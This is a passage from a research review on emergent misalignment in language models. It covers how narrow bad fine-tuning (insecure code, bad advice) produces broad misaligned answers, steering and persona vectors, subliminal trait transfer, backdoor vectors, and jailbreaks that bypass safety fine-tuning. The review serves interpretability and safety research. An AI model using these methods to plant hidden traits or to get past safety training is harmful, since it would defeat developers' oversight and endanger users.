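| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

The vectors clearly cause harmful answers, and vectors from a model trained on secure code had no comparable effect. But the harmful vectors do not reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, which slightly lowered the rate of harmful answers on this benchmark in Gemma and Llama, while the vectors raised it sharply. The effect also depends on the strength at which the vector is added. In Qwen3.5-27B, adding the average change at its actual size (strength 1) produced harmful answers only 0.3% of the time. The rate peaked at 37.4% at strength 2.5 and fell to zero at strength 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent.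 At strength 3 it was 12.8%, compared with 23.3% in the main experiment, so other settings evidently matter too.

The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B also often put unrequested code into its harmful answers, scoring 40 out of 100 for this, compared with 11 for the steered model. The vectors seem to have carried over the harmfulness without most of the coding habit. However, this harmfulness may not be emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had asked mostly open-ended questions, whereas Cao and colleagues used harmful requests, on which a vector that merely weakened refusal would also score highly. The effect also involves more than a few directions. When Cao and colleagues kept only the part of the vectors inside a small subspace, the rate of harmful answers kept rising until the subspace had ten dimensions.

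### Dependence on the training method

None of these replacement tests shows that the fine-tuned model needs the vector. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested whether it does. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats, for example, writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" copy trained on the numbers comes to prefer cats too. Blank and colleagues computed the average change in the student's activations. Adding this vector to the untrained model's activations produced the preference. Resetting the component of the student's activations along this vector to its original value removed more than half of the preference, so the rest must depend on something else.

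They also steered teachers with a vector they had chosen and trained students on the outputs. The students learned that vector even when it was random. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can install a constant vector, because they knew in advance which vector the students should learn. But the effect was weaker and less consistent under full fine-tuning, and subliminal learning itself occurred only with low-rank training.

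The training data matter too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects with their originals and found a consistent shift in activations, even at the start of random web pages. Adding more of this shift made the fine-tuned models write text resembling their training data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the shift. A constant shift is an easy solution when every training example has the same theme, but training on a broad mixture may not produce one.

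### When steering vectors fail

A vector can also work on average but fail on many individual prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards 36 behaviours, using difference-in-means vectors from 250 pairs of examples and testing each on 500 questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

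Steering worked best when the differences within the example pairs pointed the same way. If they all did, the average difference would be as long as a typical individual one, but differences in conflicting directions cancel out and make the average shorter. Individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of example overlapped less along the vector.

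Braun's results also show that two vectors with similar benchmark results may not be interchangeable on a given prompt. Seven ways of writing the example prompts gave vectors for the same behaviour with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors had similar average effects and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. They agreed much less on individual questions, and some pairs even tended to succeed on different questions.

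A steering vector can fail even when the model represents the concept. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested simple tasks such as completing "Paris is the capital of". At a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small trained network could recover the right answer from the activations more than 70% of the time, but adding a difference-in-means vector there had no effect. Steering worked only in late layers, where the answer could already be decoded by applying the model's own output vectors to the activation. Across 24 other concepts, the accuracy of this direct decoding predicted how well steering worked, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The rule may not extend to vectors found by training. The best layer for one of Wang and colleagues' hidden functions was layer 2, and their backdoor vector acted through attention, an effect that direct decoding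 cannot detect.

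## Training experiments on a shared persona subspace

A vector that reproduces the effects of fine-tuning could have caused them, but training may not have relied on it. To test whether it did, researchers have to intervene during training. They have mostly done this with emergent misalignment, in which a model learns broad bad behaviour that its training examples never contained. One proposed explanation is that the model already represents bad characters, and that different kinds of bad examples all bring out the same one. If so, a developer could find that representation before fine-tuning and block it.

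### The basic experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the original insecure-code experiment in more detail. Its training examples were coding requests answered with insecure code and no comment. After fine-tuning on them, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. To look for effects beyond coding, the researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Most studies count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 20% afterwards, and the newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%.

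For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained other models on secure code, on the same insecure code but with a user who asked for vulnerabilities, and on answers that comply with harmful requests. None became misaligned in the same broad way. The models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused them, so emergent misalignment is not just a loss of refusal. They hypothesise that emergent misalignment depends on the intent the examples imply. A user who asks for vulnerable code gives the assistant an innocent reason to write it.

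The effect also occurs when the training data contains no code. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then deleted the instruction and used the 14,927 sequences as training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Models trained on them also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question's format resembled that of the training data. The effect does not require earlier alignment training, because a base Qwen model trained on insecure code became misaligned too. That model answered every question in code, so its exact rate of misalignment is hard to interpret.

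Stopping training early does not look like a solution. In a Qwen coding model, misaligned choices became more likely under insecure than under secure training after about 40 steps. Coding behaviour under the two kinds of training had diverged earlier, but was still improving at that point.

### Persona vectors, persona features and the assistant axis

In their 2025 paper "Persona Vectors", Chen, Arditi and colleagues computed a vector for each character trait as the difference in means between responses that show the trait and responses that do not. Adding or subtracting these vectors changed the level of emergent misalignment, both in finished models and during training. Drake and Eberstadt explain that adding the vector for a bad trait during fine-tuning can stop the model from acquiring the trait, because the vector already produces the behavior in the training examples and fine-tuning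 does not have to change the weights to produce it. Penalizing the trait direction worked less well because, according to Nadaf, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the relevant directions instead of choosing a trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, and on insecure code, and every dataset caused broad misalignment. They analysed the models with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after this fine-tuning, steered with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

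The most effective of the ten features represents what the researchers call a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and it sometimes became active before any sampled answer was bad. Fine-tuning on about 200 good examples reversed the misalignment.

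Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training draws on something the model already represents. But they chose their features by examining misaligned models, and any feature chosen this way is bound to look important.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped characters in general, without any bad fine-tuning. They had three models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and averaged the activations for each character. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among characters, depending on the model. Along the direction that accounted for the most variation, the model's ordinary assistant character was almost at one end, next to roles such as reviewer and consultant.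 They defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average over the other characters.

Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to identify as someone else, and strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Lu and colleagues also found that models drift away from the assistant in some conversations, such as those with emotionally vulnerable users, and that limiting this drift reduced harmful answers. In the one model whose base version they could test, Gemma 2 27B, the main character directions were nearly identical before and after instruction training. They obtained the base model's directions by running it on the instruction-tuned model's answers, so the result shows that the base model distinguishes the characters but doesn't show that it would play them the same way.

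### A subspace extracted before fine-tuning

Nadaf avoided the selection problem by saving his candidate directions before he ran any bad fine-tune. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer 12 questions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code) under a neutral system prompt. He then ran each answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. The answer's wording was identical both times, so any difference in activations over it had to come from the description of the writer. Nadaf recorded the difference at 24 layers, which gave 288 vectors per subject, and kept the four strongest directions for each subject.

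The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by an average of 0.513 (range 0.479 to 0.545), which is 657 times the chance level of 0.00078.

Nadaf also ran the same procedure with prompts that varied the writing style or the topic instead of the writer's character. The style subspaces overlapped across subjects by 0.801, or 1,025 times chance, and the topic subspaces by 0.455, or 582 times chance. Almost any consistent change to the system prompt apparently produces a large overlap by this measure, so the persona ratio is weak evidence for a distinct persona representation. The comparison described earlier is better evidence, because about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the style subspace and about 90% lay outside the topic subspace.

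### Blocking the subspace and adding it

For the causal tests, Nadaf extracted a separate four-dimensional subspace at each of three layers. He then trained the model with LoRA on narrow bad advice and removed the subspaces from the activations throughout training. The model gave misaligned answers to 27.7% of unrelated questions when nothing was removed, 0.0% when the extracted subspaces were removed, and 27.5% when random subspaces of the same dimension were removed.

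Nadaf's directions partly overlap with the assistant axis (average cosine 0.565), so the intervention might have worked by disturbing the assistant character in general. He repeated the experiment with the subspaces made perpendicular to the axis, and the rate was still 0.0%.

Adding the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made it give misaligned answers. As the strength increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. At the highest of these strengths, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions.

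The sufficiency result is convincing for this model. The prevention result is harder to interpret because the narrow behaviour vanished as well. The score for giving bad advice on the trained subject was 0.902 without the intervention and 0.000 with it, though Nadaf had required in advance that it fall by no more than five points. He computed this score from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that made every answer well aligned would have lowered it automatically. Even so, a model that cannot learn to give bad advice will not generalise from it either, so the experiment does not show whether the intervention blocked the generalisation or the learning of the narrow behaviour.

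Drake and Eberstadt provide better evidence that a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming as misaligned. They removed a single persona direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, then tested the model with the removal switched off. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% with random removal. This was one training run, but the result agrees with earlier work by Casademunt and colleagues. According to Drake and Eberstadt, that work cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and sixfold in a Mistral model by removing several directions during training.

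Removing the subspace was less effective after training than during it. When Nadaf left training unchanged and removed the subspace only while the finished model generated its answers, misalignment fell by 36%, with a confidence interval of 17% to 52%. Training may have given the model other ways to produce the behaviour, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

In another experiment, he removed the subspace from the weight gradient, so that training could not change how the weights write along those directions. This barely changed the rate, which was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in a matched run without the filter.

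A possible reason is that filtering the gradient does not fix the inputs to the trained matrices. A matrix W with input x adds Wx to the residual stream, and the component of Wx along a direction v is (vᵀW)x. Filtering the gradient keeps vᵀW fixed, but training can still change x through earlier layers. For example, if vᵀW is (0, 2) and x changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the component changes from 0 to 2. Filtering the activations themselves prevents this. The two experiments also differed in which matrices Nadaf trained, so the comparison between them is not exact.

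### Testing for removal and suppression

A developer who discovers a misaligned model after training might want to edit the weights instead of training again. Nadaf tried three such edits and measured the results with a log-probability margin,

M = average of [log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)],

taken over pairs of fixed answers to questions unrelated to the training data. The margin can detect changes too small to alter how often the model actually gives a misaligned answer.

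The first edit tried to separate a standing tendency to be bad from the ability to portray a bad author when asked, then removed what was left of the tendency. This did not selectively reduce broad misalignment. The second edit subtracted the persona component from the fine-tune's weight update. It also failed, which is unsurprising because that component made up only 0.3% of the update. The third edit removed the persona directions from the output of the matrices that write to the residual stream.

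Nadaf tested whether the third edit had removed the disposition or only suppressed it. He injected the persona subspace into the edited model at increasing strength and recorded the strength at which the margin passed a threshold. If the edit had removed the disposition, the edited model should need a stronger injection than an unedited one, and its margin should then rise more slowly. Both models passed the threshold at the same strength, 0.15, and the edited model's margin rose 1.21 times as steeply as the unedited model's. When Nadaf repeated the original extraction on the edited model, about 97% of the new subspace lay inside the one he had cleared.

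The injection part of the test cannot establish this by itself. Nadaf's edit targeted how much of the direction the activations contain, and the injection adds the direction from outside. A model that had permanently stopped producing the direction would therefore still fail the test if its later layers responded to it as before. The second extraction is also needed because it shows that the edited model still produces these directions when a prompt describes a reckless writer.

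The two measurements together are a stricter check than counting bad answers, because an edited model can behave well on ordinary questions and still be easy to return to its earlier behavior. Tests of unlearning have the same problem. A trigger prompt also pushed the edited model's margin past the threshold, though Nadaf measured this at only one setting.

Other weight edits might still work. All three edits translated activation directions into weights in the same way, and Nadaf found that the resulting weight directions overlapped with the misalignment direction only at about chance level. He did not try editing the directions in which the finished models' weights had moved, which later work on weight updates examines more closely. These experiments also relied only on margins, not on judged answers.

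### When steering away makes things worse

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice with full fine-tuning and subtracted the persona direction throughout. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51% in the first run, and from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs. Subtracting a random vector of the same length instead gave 15.5% to 19.4% misalignment.

This is the opposite of the finding by Chen and colleagues, and the same arithmetic can explain both. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a component of 3 along the persona direction. If the researchers subtract 4 during training, the weights must produce a component of 7 to compensate, and the model is left with that 7 when the subtraction stops. If they add 3, the weights don't need to produce any of it. Ablation sets the component to zero whatever the weights produce, so changing what they produce along this direction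 cannot lower the loss, and the gradient does not push it either way.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude instead that removing the persona helps with covert training data, such as insecure code, and can backfire with overt data, such as bad medical advice. But they ablated the direction in one case and subtracted it in the other. Nadaf also fine-tuned on openly bad advice, and ablating the direction during training eliminated the misalignment. The reversal therefore seems more likely to come from the choice between ablation and subtraction than from the type of data, although the studies also differ in model size and fine-tuning method. Ablating the direction while training the 7B model on medical advice would settle the question.

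Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on rank show that fine-tuning does not always use the persona. When they fine-tuned the 32B model on insecure code with LoRA, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the rate of insecure code rose from 1.4% to 5.4%. Full fine-tuning on the same data moved activations slightly away from the persona direction. They suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to encode insecure coding as a separate skill, so it draws on a character already in the model that would plausibly write such code. The pattern may depend on scale, since the rate of misaligned answers from the 7B and 14B models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Greater capacity also does not always prevent misalignment, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned.

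### Do separate fine-tunes use the same persona?

Nadaf's main evidence for convergence is that training on bad medical, financial and sports advice shifted three models' activations in similar ways (the similarity of 0.90 mentioned earlier). Training on the financial advice also raised the misalignment margin on medical questions by 51, and training on the medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11.

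Drake and Eberstadt found much less sharing in the 32B model. After whitening, the cosine between the persona directions for insecure code and bad medical advice was 0.27, and the other five pairs of datasets gave 0.03 to 0.12. Separate runs on insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise does not explain the low values. Ablating the code direction did not reduce misalignment in the medical model, whereas ablating the medical model's own direction halved it.

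Nadaf compared the average shift caused by each fine-tune, while Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned with aligned answers. Nadaf's three datasets all consist of advice and come from one research group, so the models may have learned a common style as well as a common character, and his baseline of random weight updates cannot rule that out. The low cosines do not exclude a shared mechanism, because the work on steering vectors showed that different directions can act through the same later components.

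Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for such components. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice and studied the attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information between tokens. They copied each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, three ranked in the top five by this measure for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, about 0.001 heads would be expected to do so.

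Then, while each model generated answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

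Moving the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another preserved 59% to 119% of their effect on the preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the heads function similarly in all three models.

The table is weaker evidence that the heads are specific to misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three misalignment directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model, which probably made the rankings more alike. They did not report whether a harmless fine-tune would rank the same heads highly. The table is also based on nine questions and one training run per dataset.

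### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why training on a narrow task changes behaviour more broadly. On the inference account, bad examples are evidence about who is speaking. The model learned in pretraining that an author's traits go together across subjects, so evidence that the author gives reckless medical advice changes its answers on other subjects too. On the accumulation account, training strengthens whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of them also affect unrelated behaviour. The broad change is then a side effect, and the model need not represent an author at all.

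The strongest support for inference comes from pairs of datasets with the same content but different implied intent, such as the insecure code and its educational version. In another example, Drake and Eberstadt prefaced the insecure code with text presenting it as a legitimate security exercise, and misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%. Side effects alone seem unlikely to depend so much on the reason given for the code.

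Nadaf looked for the same contrast at the first training step. He calculated how far that step would move the misalignment margin, and insecure code moved it further than educational code on 69% of 75 groups of questions. But the difference was only about 7% of the movement the two datasets shared. Relative to the size of the gradients, ordinary chat data pushed towards misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did. In judged answers after full training, the educational models were somewhat worse, at 4.5% to 8.0% compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure-code models. So the intent effect, which is large in GPT-4o, was tiny in this model's gradients and absent from its behaviour.

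Drake and Eberstadt's data show a similarly large common component. Shifting the original 32B model's activations towards the persona lowered its loss on insecure code (slope −0.52), but also on secure code (slope −0.37). Most of the apparent pull towards the persona was therefore unrelated to security holes.

Nadaf also tested spreading a fixed quantity of bad data over more subjects. This should dilute the effect under accumulation but strengthen it under inference, because consistent behaviour across subjects is stronger evidence of a bad author. Training on four subjects together raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than adding up four separately trained updates did, which he treats as support for inference. However, on the full margin, which also counts the aligned answers, the same comparison gave −9.2. Judged misalignment was 26.9% for the mixture and 15.4%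 on average for single subjects, a difference that was not statistically reliable. This result should carry little weight until someone reproduces it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report several results that are easier to explain by accumulation. They trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. They also measured how fine-tuning shifted the activations on unrelated questions. A question's shift was more similar to that of the training prompts when their activations had overlapped more before fine-tuning. When the researchers reconstructed the shifts from a limited set of directions, the cosine between real and reconstructed shifts rose steadily with the number of directions and reached 0.7 to 0.9 only with 128. Four persona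 directions may control misalignment, but a bad fine-tune also changes much else.

Whichever account is right, training seems more likely to produce the broad solution. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, and misalignment was closely related to training loss, rising as the loss fell. On their 320 harmfulness questions, when one run learned the advice better than another, its alignment score was never more than about two points higher out of 100.

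In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues nevertheless found a narrow solution by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, was more robust to disturbance and had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. This influence fits the idea that pretraining makes a general bad character easy to represent. A lower loss would favour the broad solution whether or not that idea is correct.

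The evidence is compatible with a mixture of accumulation and inference. Fine-tuning of almost any kind seems to push a model somewhat towards misaligned answers (accumulation), and the implied intent of the examples then changes how far it goes (inference). Nadaf argues that his prevention result favours inference because the subspace existed before training. But accumulation also works through existing directions that already affect several behaviours, so blocking them would prevent misalignment under that account too.

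### How far the central result extends

Nadaf's study has one author and uses one model and one adaptation method, LoRA. No one has repeated his extraction in another model. Emergent misalignment varies widely between models, and Nadaf cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein that largely failed to reproduce it in open-weight models. Because his random control is weak, as described earlier, the comparison between 0.0% and 27.5% may overstate how specific the effect is.

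The origin of the subspace is also uncertain. Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been through instruction and safety training, so it existed before the bad fine-tune but not necessarily before alignment training. Drake and Eberstadt separated misaligned from aligned answers using a base model's activations, with an AUROC of about 0.89, which suggests that pretraining supplies at least part of the representation. But steering the base model along the direction mostly made its text incoherent. Repeating Nadaf's extraction on the base version of Qwen2.5-14B would show whether the subspace comes from pretraining alone or whether training a model to be a good assistant also helps form it.

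## Comparing weight updates across fine-tuned models

Nadaf looked for the persona in the weights by translating directions from the activations, but his edits failed. Other researchers compare the weight updates directly. This requires no prompts, so they could find what two fine-tunes share even if nobody knows which questions bring out the behaviour. They do need a baseline, because any two fine-tunes of the same model may have similar updates, whether or not they are misaligned.

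### Five hundred adapters of one model

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, claim that networks of the same architecture converge on a common low-dimensional subspace of weights, largely regardless of task, data or starting point. Their largest test on a language model uses 500 rank-16 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct, each trained on a different task. These are ordinary instruction tasks, so the result can serve as a baseline for claims about safety.

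For each layer, they stacked the A factors from all 500 adapters. Each A has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers, so the stack has 8,000 rows. They subtracted the average row and used the SVD to find the directions along which the rows varied most, then did the same for B. In every layer, most of the variation lay in 16 or fewer directions.

That number applies to one factor of one matrix in one layer. An adapter still needs 16 coefficients for each of the factor's 16 rows, or 256 numbers instead of 65,536. "Most" is also imprecise, because Kaushik and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off by eye or dropping every direction that explains less than 1% of the variance. Many such directions could together explain a substantial share.

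To test the subspace, they took adapters for nine tasks that they had left out when computing it, and projected those adapters onto it. They scored the answers with Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's word sequence a model reproduces. The original adapters scored 73.7. The projected adapters scored 55.8 when the subspace was based on 50 other models, 66.1 with 150, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. Because the test started from existing adapters, it shows that compressing them loses little when the subspace is based on enough models, but not that the other tasks contain the solution to a new one.

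The rebuilt adapters also seem to have used more than 16 directions. For a stack of 8,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, keeping 16 directions would reduce memory use by a factor of about 170. Kaushik and colleagues report a factor of 19, which would correspond to keeping more than 100.

Shared random seeds may explain part of the result. LoRA training normally starts A at random values and B at zero. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) compares LoRA adapters for LLaMA2-7B trained on classification and summarisation with the same or different seeds. The A matrices were highly similar across tasks when the seed was the same, but had little in common when the seeds differed, even if the task was the same.

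If all 500 Mistral adapters started from the same A and training changed it only slightly, the stack would contain 500 near-copies of the same 16 rows. The SVD would have at most 16 strong directions, regardless of what the adapters had learned. If the adapters had started from 500 different seeds and training had changed A just as little, the top 16 directions would account for only about 1% of the variation. A sharp drop after 16 directions in A is therefore weak evidence of shared knowledge unless the seeds differed.

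Results for B are more informative because B starts at zero, so everything in it comes from training. Its first update combines the error signals from the original model on the training data. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing* found that B matrices were relatively similar even across seeds, which suggests that different tasks produce partly similar error signals.

Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. Only the product BA affects the model, and infinitely many pairs of factors give the same product. For any invertible matrix R,

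BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A).

The analysis therefore describes the factors that standard training happens to store. Decomposing the products of these factors would avoid this ambiguity and most of the seed problem.

### Complete weights and models trained from scratch

Some of the study's other collections consist of complete weights. One contains 50 fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models. Each matrix in these models is W₀ + ΔW, where the pretrained weights W₀ are the same in every model and usually much larger than the update ΔW. The simpler version of the procedure subtracts only an average row, which leaves W₀ in place. The leading directions it finds would then mostly describe what the models inherited from pretraining.

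Models trained separately from random weights do not have this problem. Kaushik and colleagues tested nine such ResNet-50 image classifiers. When they rebuilt each model from a subspace based on the others, average accuracy on five datasets fell from 81.0% to 77.9%. But they treated each small filter as a separate vector, so the subspace for 3 by 3 filters lies in a space of only nine dimensions. Most of ResNet-50's layers use 1 by 1 filters, which have a single number each and cannot be reduced further. The result is therefore little evidence about matrices with thousands of rows and columns.

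They also tested 20 generators of three-dimensional shapes, again trained from scratch, whose weights are ordinary matrices. Rebuilding these models from the subspace raised their average distance to the true shape from 0.051 to 0.087, even though the subspace had been fitted to data that included them and kept 95% of the variance.

Training on a new task within the subspace gives better evidence that tasks share directions. For each of six language tasks, Kaushik and colleagues built a subspace from models for the other tasks and trained only the coefficients. The average score was 84.0, compared with 83.7 for ordinary LoRA. A random subspace of the same size would be the natural control, since Aghajanyan and colleagues found that random subspaces can also work well. An earlier study by Zhang, Liu and Shao did include that control, and directions from other tasks outperformed random ones.

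Ordinary fine-tunes of one model therefore probably share directions, though these tests fall well short of showing that the directions are universal. For safety research, an overlap far above k/d is no longer surprising. To be evidence of structure specific to misalignment, the overlap between two misaligned fine-tunes must exceed that between comparable harmless ones.

### Three ways to train the same safeguard

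An early comparison of safety training methods, by Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, used a small artificial world in which they could control what counted as unsafe. Each input combined an operation with some content. The idea is that "design" is harmless with "bicycle" and harmful with "bomb", so neither part settles the matter alone. Jain and colleagues replaced the words with abstract tokens and taught a small transformer to carry out the operations. They then trained it to output a special "null" token on unsafe combinations, in three ways:

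- Supervised training raises the probability of the null answer.
- Unlearning does the same while lowering the probability of the harmful answer. It minimises L(null answer) − γ·L(harmful answer), where L is the loss on an answer and γ sets the balance.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the null answer relative to the harmful one, measured against the model before safety training.

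The update to the first MLP matrix in the last two layers had the same form under all three methods. Its output directions lay mostly outside the space that the original matrix could write to. Its strongest input directions responded to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Successful jailbreaks produced activations that resembled those of safe inputs, so the update barely acted on them.

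The finding about output directions is meaningful only in comparison with ordinary instruction training, whose updates lay outside the original matrix's range much less. The first MLP matrix in such a model has four times as many outputs as inputs, so even a random output direction has at least three quarters of its squared length outside that range.

DPO and unlearning separated safe from unsafe activations more widely than supervised training did, and made the model harder to attack. Jain and colleagues then scaled the updates, using W + αΔW in place of W + ΔW. Increasing α from 0 to 1 gradually separated the two kinds of input. Extending the supervised update beyond its trained length (α > 1) made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs. The supervised update apparently had a useful direction but was too small.

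None of this shows that the three updates point the same way, because Jain and colleagues compared each update only with the original weights. Two updates can both be perpendicular to the original weights and also to each other. The study is therefore better evidence that the updates are compact than that they share a direction. They may be compact partly because the experiment used the same token for every refusal, which is the extreme case of the repetitive openings in Labunets's theory.

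Comparisons of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B showed broadly similar patterns. However, the difference between a base and a chat model comes from all of its instruction training as well as its safety training.

Later work suggests that how much an update overlaps with the original weights depends on the fine-tuning method. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compares safety training by rank-4 LoRA and by full fine-tuning in 14-billion-parameter models. The LoRA updates overlapped less with the original weights than the full fine-tuning updates did, in both input and output directions. If a study compares a LoRA safety update with an ordinary update from full fine-tuning, any difference could therefore come from LoRA rather than from the safety training.

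### Comparing misaligned models

In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, Arturi and colleagues (2025) directly compared the weight updates of models that had become broadly misaligned after training on different narrow datasets, a comparison Jain and colleagues had not made. They reported relatively high cosine similarities between the updates, and principal angles that indicated shared subspaces.

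They also interpolated between models. If two fine-tunes have updates ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, an interpolated model has weights

W₀ + (1 − t)ΔW₁ + tΔW₂,

with t between 0 and 1. The interpolated models stayed coherent and broadly misaligned. That is what one would expect if the two updates shared a harmful component. Suppose ΔW₁ = s + a and ΔW₂ = s + b, where s is the shared part. Halfway between them the update is s + (a + b)/2, which keeps all of s and only half of each specific part.

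Interpolation could give the same result without any shared component, however, if each update at half strength were enough to cause misalignment, or if the two halved updates had similar effects through different mechanisms. Averaging a misaligned update with one from a harmless fine-tune would test the first possibility. If the resulting model were just as misaligned, successful interpolation would be poor evidence of a shared direction.

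The similarities have a further possible cause. Narrow datasets in this field often have the same format, such as a short question followed by a confident paragraph of advice, and learning the format changes the weights too. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, by Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger, uses a method that largely removes this component. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on answers that showed a trait and another on answers that showed its opposite, then subtracted one set of weights from the other:

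w = θ₊ − θ₋.

If the first update is f + b and the second is f − b, where f is the effect of the format and b is the effect of the behaviour, their difference w is 2b. The format cancels exactly only if both runs learn it to the same extent. A model that already gives the good answers may hardly change when trained on them, so some of f would remain in w.

Adding w to a model's weights changed its behaviour, often on questions unlike the training data. For sycophancy, this generalised further than adding a vector to the activations, and it affected the content of answers as well as their tone. Fierro and Roger also computed such a vector for "evil" and compared it with the updates of other fine-tunes. With a few exceptions, the cosine similarity distinguished datasets that cause emergent misalignment from control datasets. This is better evidence of convergence than similarity between two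 raw updates, because much of the common format has been removed from one side of the comparison and the controls provide a baseline for harmless fine-tunes. Fierro and Roger used LoRA, which they found worked better for this purpose than full fine-tuning.

### Deleting weights before fine-tuning

Similar updates might still contribute nothing to the behaviour. To test cause, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, deleted individual weights and measured what the models could no longer do. For each weight w, they calculated

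score = w × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the model's loss on examples of the unwanted behaviour. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly minus this score. If w is 0.5 and the gradient is −2, the score is −1, and deleting the weight raises the loss by about 1. The weight was therefore helping to produce the behaviour. They picked the weights that helped most, spared any that also ranked highly on ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

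In the experiment on emergent misalignment, weights were scored on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. The selected weights, at most 0.01% of the total, were deleted before the model was fine-tuned on one of the three datasets. The usual thresholds for alignment and coherence applied, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also outside the subject of the training data.

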